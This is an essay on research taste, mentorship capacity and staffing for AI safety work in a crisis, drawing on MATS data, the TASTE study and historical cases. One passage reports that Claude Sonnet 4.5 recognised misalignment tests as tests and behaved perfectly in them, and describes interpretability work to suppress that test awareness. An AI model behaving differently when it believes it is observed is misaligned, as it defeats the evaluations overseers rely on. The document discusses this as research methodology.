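By contrast, mentors' ratings make the skills look like a single one. Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of ratings that captures the most variation between fellows. If the four ratings were unrelated, that combination would capture about 25% of the variation. In four cohorts it captured 60% to 69%. The analysis concludes that mentors were mostly rating overall quality.

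If every pair of ratings has the same correlation, r, the best combination captures a share of (1 + 3r) / 4. Shares of 60% and 69% correspond to correlations of about 0.47 and 0.59, so the four ratings were closely related but far from identical. A second combination captured another 21 to 23%, nearly as much as a single rating contributes, so calling them "one thing" is an exaggeration.

None of the four ratings was for taste, so the finding can't show whether taste and execution are correlated. It does show that mentors' ratings don't distinguish well between skills.

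One likely cause of the correlation is the halo effect, the tendency for a good overall impression of someone to raise every rating they get. If two abilities are unrelated, but each rating depends equally on the ability and on the mentor's overall impression, the two ratings will correlate at 0.5, about as strongly as those MATS collected. Some mentors also rate more generously than others, which raises the correlation when the analysis pools their fellows. The abilities themselves may also be correlated, because people who know a subject well usually do better research in it.

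An unreliable test has the opposite effect to a halo. Suppose taste and coding ability truly correlate at 0.5, the taste test has a reliability of 0.78, and the coding test has a reliability of 0.6. The test scores will then correlate at about

0.5 × √(0.78 × 0.6) ≈ 0.34

If the fellowship then admits only people with high coding scores, so that the spread shrinks to 40%, the correlation among those admitted falls to about 0.14. An analyst with only the test scores might conclude that taste and coding are nearly separate skills, while another studying the same fellows with only the mentors' ratings might conclude that they are almost the same skill. The MATS data are ambiguous in roughly this way. They are compatible with two distinct skills, two closely related ones, and much in between.

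A better study would measure each skill in more than one way and use different judges for each. One group of researchers could assess a fellow's code without seeing the research plan, and another could assess the plan without seeing the code. The study would ideally include some people the fellowship would normally reject, and would repeat the measurements after a year. If the two assessments of taste agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the assessments of execution, there would be good reason to treat the skills as distinct.

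### What employers can see

Employers have usually watched people work for longer than a test lasts. In MATS's interviews of early 2024 and late 2025, they treated research taste and execution skill quite differently. MATS, which trains researchers for these employers, chose the interviewees and summarised their impressions. MATS warns in the later write-up that it is not a quantitative study.

In 2024, MATS concluded that Iterators are easier to recognise than Connectors, both from CVs and from tests. It also concluded that, of two people with the same CodeSignal score, the one who finished faster is the stronger Iterator. The later admissions data give little support to such fine distinctions. The method interviewees most widely agreed on for identifying Connectors, who create new research agendas, was long conversations with several experts, usually over some weeks. One interviewee said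 there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

Some growing organisations said that taste and vision seemed to go with an unwillingness to compromise. For management roles, they preferred people who worked well with others, because taste "can otherwise be handled by existing leadership". This suggests that employers think one person can supply taste to a team. But the link between taste and stubbornness may come from selection, like the negative correlations at MATS. A candidate who is both difficult and short of ideas rarely gets an interview, so the difficult people employers meet mostly have good ideas.

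By late 2025, MATS was describing research taste as perhaps the most essential skill to develop in technical researchers and the most elusive. Employers said the usual three-month fellowship project was often too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. This is also a serious problem for the MATS data, because mentors rated fellows after watching them for a similar period or less. A high rating may reflect the fellow's judgment, the mentor's, or a mixture that neither could separate.

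Some employers wanted longer trials for this reason. Others wanted shorter ones, of about four weeks, so that they could assess four or five times as many people and see who worked well in their organisation. Both requests make sense if employers can judge execution within a month but need much longer to judge independence. That would support the idea that the skills are distinct, but it wouldn't show that independence takes longer to learn, since the results of a newcomer's first independent choice may take a year to come in.

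Employers get round this by relying on people who have already worked with a candidate. They told MATS that a recommendation from a safety researcher whose standards they knew was the most important signal in hiring, ahead of interviews and publications. One complained that most professors call all their students brilliant. MATS's selection analysis, *Convergent & exploratory analyses*, found less value in references. Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation got slightly better ratings from their mentors, but knowing this added almost no predictive value beyond the scores reviewers had given their applications. However, the analysis considered only where referees worked, while employers care about who the referee is and what they say.

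The interviews also give reason to doubt that execution skill transfers quickly. At the leading AI companies, some safety staff do research while others build the results into products, where making a model safer must not make it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS reports that outsiders cannot learn the product work and that it requires senior engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. Companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. During a surge, a newcomer could perhaps run a useful experiment within weeks but still be unable to put the result into a working product safely.

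Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that a growing number of mentors care mainly about whether fellows can carry out research, usually in machine learning. He was replying to a critic who thought the fellowship paid too little attention to strategic judgment, and added that most of the technical mentors the critic admired seemed to think people can learn strategy and taste on the job. The critic agreed that this was often true, but worried about recruiting people who did not care much about the risks, and doubted that most mentors knew what mattered most for the field.

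This is Kidd's impression of other people's opinions, and Kidd gave no figures. The mentors also have a reason to prefer good executors, who can help with the mentors' projects straight away. But their view is compatible with the employers' complaint that taste is hard to find, because people can learn taste on the job and still need years to do it. If that is how taste develops, mentors can sensibly hire for execution, as long as they keep choosing the problems themselves in the meantime.

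## How newcomers work on a senior researcher's judgment

When mentors hire newcomers for execution skill and keep choosing the problems themselves, the newcomers rely on the mentors' research taste. A surge of newcomers would depend on this arrangement, which Anthropic's fellowship already uses. Most of its fellows have published, and in one project, fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in blockchain contracts, as well as two previously unknown flaws.

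### What fits in a written proposal

Fellows choose from projects that senior researchers have already thought through. For the late 2025 and early 2026 cohorts, full-time researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, wrote 93 proposals. According to Baig and colleagues, who used the proposals as source material for the TASTE study, each is about 700 words long and describes four months' work for one or two people.

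Even a shorter document can settle many decisions in advance. The proposals that Claude wrote for TASTE, modelled on the human ones, have 200 to 250 words under four headings: problem, research questions, deliverable and approach. One approach section includes a three-week estimate for the main engineering, an extra experimental condition so that a negative result would still answer the question, and a description of the design's weakest part with a way to check it. A senior researcher could give a newcomer the expected results, the known confounds and a condition for stopping in about as many words.

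Baig and colleagues told TASTE's judges not to penalise a proposal for a poor choice of model or dataset, because fellows could fix that during the project. A project could also be slightly too long for four months. But an idea that needed a drastic change of plan to become a good project was unacceptable, because "the info that conveys the taste needs to already be present". On this view, most of the strategic taste goes into the proposal, and much of the tactical taste has to come during the work.

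### One project, decision by decision

TASTE was itself a fellowship project. Baig was the fellow, and the other two researchers, Joren and Benton, work at Anthropic. TASTE does not report who made each decision, but it describes them in enough detail to show which ones a mentor could have settled beforehand.

The project tested whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. A mentor could explain that question in a paragraph, along with the reason for asking it, which is that models may soon have to do some safety research themselves, and the measure of success, which is agreement with experienced researchers. Preparing usable material took closer attention. The team had Claude work backwards from the 93 proposals to the questions that might have prompted them. Only by reading Claude's questions could somebody find out that some were too vague and others gave away the original idea.

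For the first experiments, a mentor can insist on a pilot and warn about known confounds. The team ran a pilot before its main data collection. It also showed each pair of options in both orders, because it knew that language models often change their preference when the options swap places. This was a sensible precaution, since swapping the order moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

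Nobody could have listed every confound in advance. When the team showed the models examples of researchers' past preferences, some models' scores rose. But the team had also asked the models to justify their answers in about 100 words, and it saw from these justifications that models were often just checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. It decided that this was not research judgment and left the examples out of the benchmark, though a mentor who saw only the scores might well have kept them.

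The team also noticed that one proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that first qualified for the benchmark. They limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Such a problem can't be seen in an overall accuracy figure, so a mentor would have learned of it only if somebody had counted the appearances and mentioned it.

Before the project began, a mentor could have written a stopping rule to end it if researchers agreed no more often than chance, because the benchmark would then have no right answers. Overall agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% afterwards, which would have triggered the rule. The benchmark was still possible because agreement reached 68% among judgments that researchers felt confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues had good reasons to expect better judgments in this group, but they compared six groups (three levels of confidence, before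 and after discussion). With that many groups, chance alone would produce a result this striking in perhaps 4% of studies, and more often if one person's odd views affect several comparisons. A more careful stopping rule would have specified in advance which group's agreement would decide whether to continue.

When it is time to write the paper, the mentor can say which claim the project was meant to support. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that readers remember only a few ideas from a paper, and that a key limitation belongs in the abstract. Someone who knows the data must decide how strongly to state the claim. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with their benchmark 77% of the time, but the figure depends partly on which surplus pairs they removed. They report that it ranged from 70% to 82% when they removed pairs at random. If a newcomer had not tried the alternative, the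 mentor would have approved a firmer number than the data justify.

### How much the mentor decides

Mentors differ in how much of a project they choose. In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, they most commonly shaped their fellows' projects. Some had more control and either assigned a topic or offered a list of options.

The researchers Nanda supervises rely heavily on his research taste. He takes on about eight MATS fellows every six months or so, puts them in pairs, and meets each pair once a week. He cannot write their code and often does not read it. He told 80,000 Hours that he just hopes it is not full of bugs. He contributes research taste and a sense of priorities, which take him little time to apply and would be hard for the fellows to replicate.

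But Nanda also tries to select people who can already work fairly independently and have decent judgment of their own. For the winter 2023–24 cohort, he first trained 30 people for about a month, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs. He kept ten, mainly based on their work in the sprint. MATS as a whole accepted 15% of 429 applicants that winter, and the rate for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

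These fellows therefore needed to rely less on a senior researcher's judgment than an average newcomer would. An organisation in a crisis could adopt the weekly meetings immediately, but the selection process would take a month and require three candidates for every place. Without that selection, its senior researchers would probably have to make many small decisions that Nanda leaves to his fellows. Employers' doubts about whether fellows can work without close supervision suggest that even careful selection does not remove the need for a senior researcher's judgment.

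### Newcomers asked to set their own direction

Refine, a three-month programme in 2022, tried to have newcomers work without relying on a senior researcher's taste. Adam Shimi ran it at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, for people interested in conceptual alignment research. Researchers in this area try to work out, mostly by argument, what the alignment problem consists of and what would count as solving it.

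Shimi wanted researchers with radically new agendas. He argued in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that newcomers who learn from an established researcher absorb that person's assumptions and later find it hard to see the problem differently. Refine therefore gave its five participants one generalist mentor, Shimi himself, instead of specialists. After two weeks of reading and discussion, they spent ten weeks developing their own ideas. A participant would propose an idea, discuss its assumptions and limits with Shimi, and then either close it or explore the questions it had raised.

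None of the five participants met the target, according to Shimi's review, *What I Learned Running Refine* (Conjecture, 2022). Two were pursuing their own research, but it did not differ radically from established approaches. A third was still developing a direction, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt unready to work on alignment directly. However, the five had together published about 25 posts, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply.

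Comparing this result with the 65% of Anthropic's fellows who published would be unfair, because a new research agenda is much harder to produce than a paper. Five people are also too few to show much. Even in a programme with a 45% success rate, there would be a 5% chance that all five would fail.

Shimi blamed the programme's design more than its aim. He had advertised within a narrow community, so he was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. Every participant needed to improve at something important, such as generating ideas or coping with the strain of independent work. He also thought he should have begun with an overview of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in accounts of the alignment problem. He came to doubt the aim too, because training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to someone else.

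A commenter on *What I Learned Running Refine* pointed out that MATS matched every fellow with a mentor, while Refine's participants had no mentors in that sense. The two programmes also had different goals, so comparing them cannot show how much the mentors contributed.

Refine illustrates why it is harder to borrow a senior researcher's judgment in conceptual work. The 93 Anthropic proposals all came from empirical research, where a senior researcher can describe an experiment that nobody has run. In conceptual research, finding the right question may be most of the job, and a senior researcher who could write that question down would have little left to delegate. Newcomers can still get criticism, as Refine's participants did, but every new idea takes up more of the senior researcher's time.

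Experimental work has a milder form of the same difficulty. Nanda says that exploring the problem often takes more than half of an interpretability project. During that stage, researchers do not yet know which hypothesis to test. Newcomers often take the lack of a clear plan as a sign that they are failing, or get stuck on the first thing that looks promising. They can learn from a written proposal to expect this, but not what they will find.

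### Whether judgment passes on

Borrowing a senior researcher's judgment would be more valuable if newcomers gradually acquired it themselves. The available studies cover academic careers, which last far longer than a surge.

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used records of nearly 40,000 scientists to compare people whose mentors later won prizes with similar people whose mentors had comparable records at the time but won none. Those trained by future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win a prize, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field. Because the mentors' records were comparable, the difference may come from something those records do not capture, such as taste. But a mentor's later fame could also have helped former students' careers.

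These protégés did best when they worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, the magazine of his business school, that a protégé should take the mentor's tacit knowledge and use it to do original work. He also thinks mentors pass on such knowledge best in person. If he is right, a good mentor mainly teaches a way of working, which protégés then apply to problems the mentor did not choose.

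Surge staff may still have good reason to work on their mentors' problems. Ma and colleagues measured success over whole careers, and the best way to become an eminent scientist may be a poor way to produce useful results within six months. In a crisis, a newcomer might reasonably give up some long-term development to work on a problem that an expert has already judged important.

The timing of mentorship may matter too. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical science, and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to trainees' success than graduate mentors did. Perhaps people learn more from an expert's judgment once they can already do the work. That would favour giving the best mentors to newcomers with strong execution skills. But postdoctoral supervisors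 also choose from people who already have a research record, so they may just pick more promising trainees.

Another way to measure a senior researcher's influence is to see what happens when it suddenly stops. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% compared with similar scientists who had not lost a collaborator, and did not recover.

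The details suggest that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. Output fell more among those who worked on closely related topics, and among co-authors of the most heavily cited stars. It did not fall more among co-authors of stars with strong connections to government funders, as it should have if the stars had mainly supplied influence. Those who had worked with the star closely or recently did not lose significantly more than the others, so the loss does not seem to have been mainly one of the star's labor.

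Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results do not measure mentorship, because the co-authors were established faculty members. They had their own laboratories and their own taste, so losing one collaborator among many might well harm them less than it would harm a newcomer who relied on a single mentor for every important decision. The study supports the idea that access to a good researcher's ideas has continuing value, but it cannot be used to estimate how much surge staff would gain.

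### What the mentor does not see

A mentor who meets a newcomer once a week sees only the results the newcomer chooses to bring, and a newcomer who does not recognise an anomaly will not bring it.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a misleadingly good result that could have gone unquestioned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, but it had been identifying them as tests. The interpretability team compared the model's activations on text saying it was in a test with those on text saying it was talking to a real user. Subtracting the difference seemed to stop the model from identifying tests as tests.

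A newcomer who expected a well-behaved model might have reported the 0% and moved on to the next experiment. A senior researcher could have prevented this by telling the newcomer to read the raw transcripts whenever a result is perfect. Such instructions take little effort and probably catch many errors, but they cover only surprises that someone has met before or can imagine. Bugs are even harder to catch for a mentor who does not read the code, because nobody has a reason to check a wrong number that looks plausible.

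Waiting also wastes time. If a question arises at a random point between weekly meetings, the newcomer waits half a week for an answer on average. Stopping work until then loses several days, and guessing may lose more if the guess is wrong and the next experiments depend on it. Nanda suggests that researchers ask themselves every day or two whether they have learned anything, and consider changing tools if they have not. This helps newcomers notice without a mentor's help that they are stuck, though they may still not know what to do about it.

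Some newcomers will also hide problems. MATS found that fellows could be reluctant to admit difficulties to the mentors who decided whether they would advance. It appointed research managers, who checked in with each fellow weekly and reported to the mentors. Fellows estimated that this help let them accomplish 14% more on average. But 40% of the mentors who worked with a research manager thought the manager could use more research experience. A manager without enough of it can report that a fellow is stuck, but may not notice that a fellow who seems to be making progress has misread the data.

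### When the senior researcher is wrong

Newcomers who rely on a senior researcher's judgment also take on its mistakes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the method that Anthropic applied to a full-sized model that year. For the first half of the year, the team tried to improve scores such as how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activations. Nanda does not think he learned much in those months.

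The team made more progress once it asked what sparse autoencoders were useful for. It tried them on specific tasks and found that they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, much simpler methods worked better. In 2025 the team announced a broader shift, from trying to understand models almost completely to working on problems where it could check whether its work helped.

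The bet was reasonable, but half a year is as long as the crisis lasts in the earlier examples. Surge staff who joined such a team at the start of 2024 could have run every experiment competently and learned little before the crisis ended. Newcomers were also being taught the method at the time. Nanda lectured on sparse autoencoders when he trained the 30 candidates for MATS in late 2023. In that winter's cohort, 44% of the research concerned interpretability.

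Nanda's remedy is proxy tasks, which researchers can attempt on today's models and which resemble what they eventually want to do. One example is making a current model believe it is not being tested. The team lets people follow their curiosity but aims to check after two weeks whether they have found something that helps with a proxy task. If not, they try another approach or problem.

Proxy tasks are especially useful to a newcomer relying on a mentor's taste, because they give feedback that does not depend on the mentor's opinion. If the newcomer's sophisticated method keeps losing to a simple one, that is evidence that the direction is poor, even if the mentor still likes it. However, the mentor usually chooses the task too, and one who is wrong about what matters can choose a task that makes a poor direction look good. Success on the task may also be weak evidence of how a method would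 work on more capable models.

Relying on several senior researchers reduces the danger. Suppose a senior researcher picks a worthwhile direction 60% of the time and a newcomer does so 20% of the time. The table shows what ten newcomers could expect if each works on one project.

| Who chooses the directions | Worthwhile projects expected | Chance that none is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| One senior researcher, one direction for all ten | 6 | 40% |
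| Each newcomer separately | 2 | 11% |
| Three senior researchers, one direction each | 6 | 6% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. Following one expert produces more good work on average than working alone, but it also makes it much more likely that everyone's work is useless. Splitting the newcomers among three experts keeps the average and removes most of that risk, if the experts' mistakes are independent. If all three trained in the same place and share its assumptions, the risk rises back towards 40%.

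MATS chooses mentors with different research agendas so that some may succeed if others fail, and it worries that supporting too many mentors with one style could steer the whole field. Researchers in the TASTE study agreed little with one another, which makes any one mentor's verdict less trustworthy. For the worry about steering the field, though, the result is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that experienced researchers do not all share the same preferences.

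Selecting for resemblance to expert work can reduce novelty, even when the experts are good. The TASTE team favoured the Claude proposals most similar to the human ones, and thought this made the selected proposals better but less novel. Newcomers who learn to propose what their mentors would have proposed may likewise improve but become less likely to find something their mentors have missed.

A prominent researcher may also affect people outside the group. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked at the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. The dead scientists' collaborators published far fewer papers in those fields afterwards, while other scientists published 8.6% more. The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from people who had not worked in the field before.

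These outsiders did well, which seems to conflict with the pivot penalty. But they chose their timing and probably entered because they had an idea that suited the field, whereas surge staff would arrive because of an emergency. The result suggests that some good ideas stay out of a field while a dominant figure is active in it. An organisation that let its most admired researcher direct the entire surge might never hear objections that would reveal a mistake.

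## How many newcomers one senior researcher can direct

However good a senior researcher's judgment is, newcomers can borrow it only for as many hours as that person can spare. If H is the number of hours a week available for supervision and h is the number each newcomer needs, the number of newcomers one person can direct is

N = H / h

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) provides data for a rough estimate of h. Fellows estimated how many hours a week their mentors spent communicating with them, and the median was 2.0 and the mean 3.0. A senior researcher with 20 hours a week for supervision could therefore direct ten newcomers by the median, or about seven by the mean.

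The mean is the better guide for planning, because the total time a group needs is the number of people multiplied by the mean. Some fellows took far more than the typical two hours, and a senior researcher with ten newcomers will probably have at least one who does. Neither figure is exact. Fellows may overstate a mentor's time by each counting the same hour of a joint meeting, or understate it because they don't know how long the mentor spends reading their drafts.

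### How little supervision is enough

Some mentors spend much less time than this. *What I like about MATS and research management*, a post by a MATS staff member, gives the default as 30 minutes a week, all of it spent on the past week's research and the next week's tasks. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows in that programme could expect at least an hour. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that takes some of these fellows for theoretical work, two or three hours is not uncommon.

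| Hours per newcomer each week | Where the figure comes from | Newcomers directed in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Default meeting, according to the staff member | 40 |
| 1 | Minimum in summer 2026 | 20 |
| 2 | Median in winter 2023–24 | 10 |
| 3 | Mean in winter 2023–24 | 6 or 7 |

The number of newcomers one senior researcher can direct varies sixfold, and nobody has measured how much worse the research gets as supervision falls. Fellows' comments suggest that the amount of supervision matters. One fellow who met a mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week near the end of the programme worked mostly alone or with help from others, and said mentorship had added little value. These fellows had passed a demanding selection process, so surge staff would probably need more help, at least at the start.

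Most MATS mentors take on far fewer than seven people. In winter 2023–24 there were about three fellows per mentor. The 2026 summer programme had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, but mentors often share projects, so a mentor may work with several fellows. Nanda's groups of eight to ten are unusually large.

### What the senior researcher gives up

Twenty hours of supervision is half a normal working week. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors about taking on one more fellow, 95% said the time would come out of their own projects.

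For three hours of supervision, a mentor gets about 40 hours of a fellow's work, so the exchange is worthwhile if an hour of the fellow's time is worth more than 7.5% of an hour of the mentor's. But supervision may displace the mentor's most valuable hours, the ones spent running experiments. A senior researcher who stops running experiments no longer gets direct feedback on their own judgment, and may direct others based on an outdated picture of what current models do.

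Mentors can also overestimate how much mentoring will help their own research. Far fewer mentors found that MATS had advanced their research agenda than had expected it to. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors, who expected more than ten weeks allowed, and a crisis would produce many first-time mentors.

Choosing the newcomers takes time too. Mentors at MATS generally set applicants difficult questions or tasks, and Nanda asked for about ten hours of work on a small open problem, all of which somebody has to read. MATS accepts that it will reject some strong applicants this way, because it considers mentors' time its bottleneck. An organisation that skipped this step in a crisis would save hours in the first week but might lose more later to people who needed constant help.

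### What research managers do

If senior researchers are short of time, a program can put someone between them and the newcomers, as MATS does with its research managers. MATS tested this in autumn 2023 with one mentor, Ethan Perez, who said the weekly reports on fellows provided "almost all of the value" of individual check-ins.

*About my Job*, a research manager's account of working for MATS in London in 2025, describes about 30 minutes of meetings per fellow each week and another hour of follow-up. In meetings, the manager talks through results, criticises plans and helps the fellow decide what to ask the mentor. Afterwards, the manager might comment on a draft, tidy up notes for the mentor or sort out access to computers. At an hour and a half per fellow, 20 hours a week would cover 13 fellows.

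Mentors liked the arrangement, but it freed little of their time. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, they estimated that it let them accomplish 12% more on average and gave them a mean of 8.9 extra productive hours over ten weeks, with a median of four. The mean works out to 53 minutes a week, less than a third of the time one more fellow would take.

The fellows got most of the benefit. All the mentors who answered thought they could have given some of the same help themselves, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time. In a later post by MATS staff, fellows estimated that they got 18% more done on average with a manager. Daniel Filan, one of the managers, points out that since each manager has about six fellows, a manager adds roughly as much as one extra fellow would. Filan thinks it is plausible but not obvious that the estimate can be taken at face value. If it is right, the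 organisation gains a fellow's worth of work without using three more hours of a mentor's week.

Research managers do not usually supply research taste. According to *About my Job*, mentors provide most of the research guidance, and a manager can often help by asking about priorities and uncertainties, even without understanding the technical details. The post also warns that a manager who is too supportive early on can let a fellow waste time on uninformative experiments.

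This makes research management one of the easier jobs to fill from outside alignment. *About my Job* is by a research manager who had spent ten years in technology roles in financial services. In *Research Manager*, a job advertisement from autumn 2026, MATS invites applications from engineering project managers and asks for two to five years of relevant experience and familiarity with the basic ideas of AI safety. The organizers of a surge could recruit such people alongside researchers, and might have to. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* reports that Ryan Kidd of MATS already considers the field short of research managers.

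### Fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers and two Connectors

People interviewed by yams and colleagues asked for about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. A layered organisation might have roughly these proportions.

If every Iterator needed three hours a week from a Connector, 50 of them would take 150 hours. With ten Amplifiers in between, two Connectors could probably direct all 50. Each Amplifier would spend 15 hours a week on five Iterators, and each Connector would spend 15 hours on five Amplifiers. A single Connector would need 30 hours, which would leave little time for creating new research agendas.

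But the ratio describes people whom existing organisations wanted to add. They already had senior researchers and a backlog of experiments, and a new crisis team might have neither. The author who recalled the request also thought that each agenda could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. In the author's view, adding only Iterators would not help much, and five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector working together on interpretability would achieve more than 30 Iterators.

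The calculation also assumes that Amplifiers can make research decisions on a Connector's behalf. If they only do what MATS's research managers do, the Iterators' questions about direction still go to the Connectors. Even at half an hour each, 50 Iterators would take up 25 hours a week.

### What gets lost between layers

Managers who pass on research decisions will get some of them wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that each senior researcher or manager directs seven people, and that each handover conveys 80% of decisions correctly. With one layer, the senior researcher directs seven newcomers personally, and 80% of decisions reach them as intended. With two layers, the senior researcher directs seven managers, who direct 49 newcomers in total, and 64% of decisions (0.8 × 0.8) reach the newcomers as the senior researcher intended.

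| Layers | Newcomers | Decisions passed on correctly | Newcomers doing the right work | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 80% | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 49 | 64% | 31 | 14 |
| 3 | 343 | 51% | 176 | 8 |

Adding layers always increases the amount of correctly directed work, because the number of people grows faster than the errors do. If misdirected work only wastes salaries and computing time, an organisation with plenty of money and computing time should keep adding layers. If each misdirected newcomer instead does as much harm as a well-directed one does good, as in the last column, the third layer makes things worse. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for most experiments but reasonable for some alignment work, because a faulty test that makes a dangerous model look safe may be worse than no test.

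Information also has to travel upwards. If a newcomer's odd result passes through two layers to reach the senior researcher, and the decision about it comes back the same way, both arrive intact only 41% of the time. A good manager would improve on these figures by correcting mistakes instead of only relaying messages, but that takes some tactical taste. Letting newcomers take urgent questions directly to the senior researcher would also help, though it would take up some of the hours that the layers were meant to save.

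### A sudden intake

In interviews in late 2025, MATS found that a shortage of senior people who can supervise others is a major bottleneck for technical organisations, even when they have money. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality falls, and growing too quickly can overwhelm an organisation. Many organisations therefore hire only people who need very little supervision.

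MATS also found that a few larger organisations had the capacity to grow but were not allowed to add staff. A crisis might remove these limits overnight, but it could not produce experienced supervisors.

A sudden intake also concentrates the demand for supervision, because newcomers need the most help when they arrive. Suppose each newcomer needs six hours a week in the first month and two hours after that. A senior researcher with 20 hours a week has time for ten people who are past their first month, but could start with only three. Two more could join in the second month and one in each of the next three months, making eight by the end of six months. Together they would have worked 37 months, compared with 60 if ten people had started on the first day and needed only two hours a week throughout.

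An organisation that took all ten at once would need 60 hours of supervision a week in the first month but have only 20. Some newcomers would wait for answers, while others would guess and perhaps spend weeks on the wrong experiment. Staggering their arrival would avoid this but take up much of the time available in the crisis. It therefore makes more sense for newcomers to go through that first month before a crisis begins.

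### The MIT Radiation Laboratory

The United States recruited scientists on a far larger scale in the Second World War. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed radar from 1940 to 1945. It grew from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people, according to the American Institute of Physics. MIT News credits the laboratory with designing almost half of the radar deployed in the war.

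The recruits were mostly university physicists, and few had worked on radar, but many had built particle accelerators and knew how to handle high-frequency equipment. They held their first group meeting on 11 November 1940. By 4 January 1941 they had a crude microwave radar on a roof, picking up echoes from buildings across the river. Their execution skill transferred within weeks, but they were far from typical newcomers, and ten people who worked at the laboratory later won Nobel Prizes.

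Others had already chosen the problems. In September 1940 a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, a source of microwaves about a thousand times as powerful as rival devices. American experts on the Microwave Committee then spent three weeks planning the programme with the British, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They chose radar for night fighters, radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns, and a long-range navigation system. The Americans were relying on the research taste of the British, who had used radar against German bombers and knew what their own equipment could not do. They could also consult Edward Bowen, a radar scientist from the British side who stayed on to work with the laboratory.

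As the laboratory grew, a steering committee met weekly to set priorities and left individual teams to carry them out. The committee eventually had about 20 members for 1,189 scientists and engineers, or roughly one for every 60. Anyone could also bypass this hierarchy and take a technical problem directly to the head of research, Isidor Rabi, who acted as an informal "scientific oracle".

The laboratory grew to this size gradually. It had about 20 scientists in November 1940, so their number doubled every ten months on average. Growth was faster at first, but the laboratory got its first radar working with only about 30 physicists. Its later size is weak evidence of how many people a senior researcher could take on in a six-month crisis.

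Radar was also easier to direct than alignment research would be, because success was easy to see. An engineer who changed a receiver could point it at an aircraft and find out whether it detected the aircraft from further away, without needing Rabi to judge the change. An alignment team can't test a lie detector on a future model in this way. Radar tests could also reveal new uses. On a test flight in March 1941, the equipment picked up surfaced submarines three miles away, a use that the laboratory had not made a priority. The armed forces also gave feedback, and by early 1945 an average of 50 officers visited the laboratory every day.

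Even with radar's clear tests, a good research direction could look like a failure for years. In the 1930s a US Army laboratory concentrated on microwaves because its head believed only their narrow beams would be precise enough for aiming guns. The equipment detected ships at 3,000 feet and vehicles at only 250, and by 1936 the Army had given up and adopted the Navy's methods. The measurements were sound, but the magnetron soon made microwaves the better choice.

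The laboratory's director, DuBridge (1946), also stressed in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory* that the radar industry came from the combined work of British laboratories, the US Army and Navy, and many companies. A surge in alignment would have fewer experienced partners. The laboratory is also a single, famous success, so we can't tell from it how often such efforts fail.

### Preparing before a crisis

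The Radiation Laboratory benefited from having its problems chosen before most of its staff arrived. An alignment organisation could also choose problems early by keeping a stock of written proposals, like those for Anthropic's fellows. Suppose a senior researcher needs four hours to explain a project from scratch, but only one if the newcomer has read a good proposal. With seven newcomers, the proposals would save 21 hours at the start, which is more than a week of supervision.

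Choosing between proposals can also be quick. In one large group of MATS mentors, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects in a single session. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences. The same process could work in a surge if somebody kept the proposals up to date. A list written in late 2023 might have included many projects on sparse autoencoders, and Google DeepMind's team would have advised against some of them a year or two later.

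Supervisors can prepare too. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort estimated that taking part had improved their mentoring by 18% on average. If this meant that each fellow needed 18% less of their time, h would fall from 3.0 hours to about 2.5, and 20 hours would be enough for eight people instead of seven. However, the mentors were rating themselves, and better mentoring may not reduce the hours each fellow needs. Training an additional supervisor would add far more places, since that person could direct another seven people.

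Research management may be a useful way to train them. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* describes a three-month job overseeing five groups, each with a mentor and three or four newcomers. The post argues that a manager sees as many projects in that time as a researcher would in more than a year, along with different mentoring styles and common mistakes. This could be valuable, since strategic taste develops slowly partly because researchers see so few outcomes. But managers mostly watch other people's decisions, and three months is too short to see how most research directions turn out. The post openly promotes the job and does not claim to be a fair comparison.

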